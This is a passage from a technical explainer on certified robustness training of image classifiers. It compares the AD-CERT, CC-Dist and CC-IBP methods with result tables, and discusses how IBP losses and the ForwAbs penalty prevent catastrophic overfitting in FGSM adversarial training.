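where t_i is the teacher's probability for class i at the original image and s_i is the student's at x_adv. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions agree. The ordinary adversarial loss always falls further if the true class's lead grows, but this one has a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the student's logits for them should differ by log 8 = 2.08. The divergence is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT no longer mixes a lower bound with an upper one.

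The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The figures for CC-Dist and CC-IBP are averages over six runs.

| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83%, 63.51% | 81.59%, 64.43% | 79.21%, 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13%, 34.89% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 53.69%, 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31%, 26.45% | 43.86%, 27.61% | 40.06%, 28.19% |
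| Reduced ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41%, 13.56% | 28.62%, 14.12% | – |

CC-Dist has higher clean and certified accuracy than CC-IBP on every benchmark, although its gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the variation between runs. AD-CERT certifies more images than CC-Dist but has lower clean accuracy.

Melis and colleagues also ran AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher and AD-CERT's settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist. Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of teacher and settings, because CC-Dist reached 64.43% in its author's experiments.

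The AD-CERT paper describes its results as the best for ReLU networks, but it uses the CTBENCH figures for the older methods. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues found an MTL-IBP network with 30.67% certified accuracy, against 28.19% for AD-CERT, and nearly the same clean accuracy. Better tuning of an existing loss therefore helped more on this dataset than distillation did.

On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT improves on the certified accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' best networks from 2018 by about 15 points at radius 2/255 but only about 4 at 8/255. Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 for SortNet, a special architecture whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

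### IBP losses against attacks alone

IBP losses can also help when nobody needs a certificate. Adversarial training can save time by replacing PGD with FGSM, an attack that takes a single step of size ε from x to a corner of the ball. But FGSM training can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero while accuracy against FGSM stays high.

A single attack step reliably finds an adversarial example only if the loss is close to linear within the ball. Networks that fail in this way are far from linear there and tend to have loose interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues found that networks trained with more attack steps had a lower IBP loss, even though their training did not use that loss, so they tested whether reducing it directly would prevent the failure.

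FGSM training of PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 failed about halfway through at ε = 8/255 and by the third epoch at ε = 24/255. Adding the IBP loss through MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the failure at both radii.

De Palma and colleagues also propose a cheaper penalty, ForwAbs. It computes interval widths as IBP does but treats every ReLU as active:

δ_1 = 2ε|W_1|1, and δ_k = |W_k|δ_(k−1) for each later layer.

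The ForwAbs training loss is the adversarial loss plus a chosen multiple of the sum of the last layer's widths. In the small network, both hidden widths are 2 and each logit has a width of 4, so the sum is 12. The IBP intervals for the logits have widths of 4, 3.5 and 3.5, which sum to 11. ForwAbs needs one additional forward pass, while IBP needs two. ForwAbs also prevented catastrophic overfitting in the FGSM experiments. A strong ℓ1 penalty on the weights did not reduce the IBP loss as much, so ForwAbs does more than keep individual weights small.

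In a further experiment, De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 for 160 epochs and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. ForwAbs used N-FGSM, a version of FGSM that adds random noise before the step. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
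| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP training gives the highest accuracy under attack, although it uses no adversarial examples. At 16/255 its lead over ten-step PGD is within the margin of error, and at 8/255 it trails by more than ten points. N-FGSM fails at the larger radii without ForwAbs, but with it N-FGSM beats five-step PGD at 24/255.

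The advantage does not carry over to CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where both versions of PGD do better than IBP and ForwAbs. IBP losses can also cause catastrophic overfitting, which they are meant to prevent. On SVHN at 12/255, N-FGSM worked well alone, but PreActResNet18 overfitted catastrophically when MTL-IBP was added. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the extreme sensitivity of MTL-IBP in deep networks. At initialisation, the IBP loss of PreActResNet18 is more than 10^10 times that of the shallower convolutional networks.
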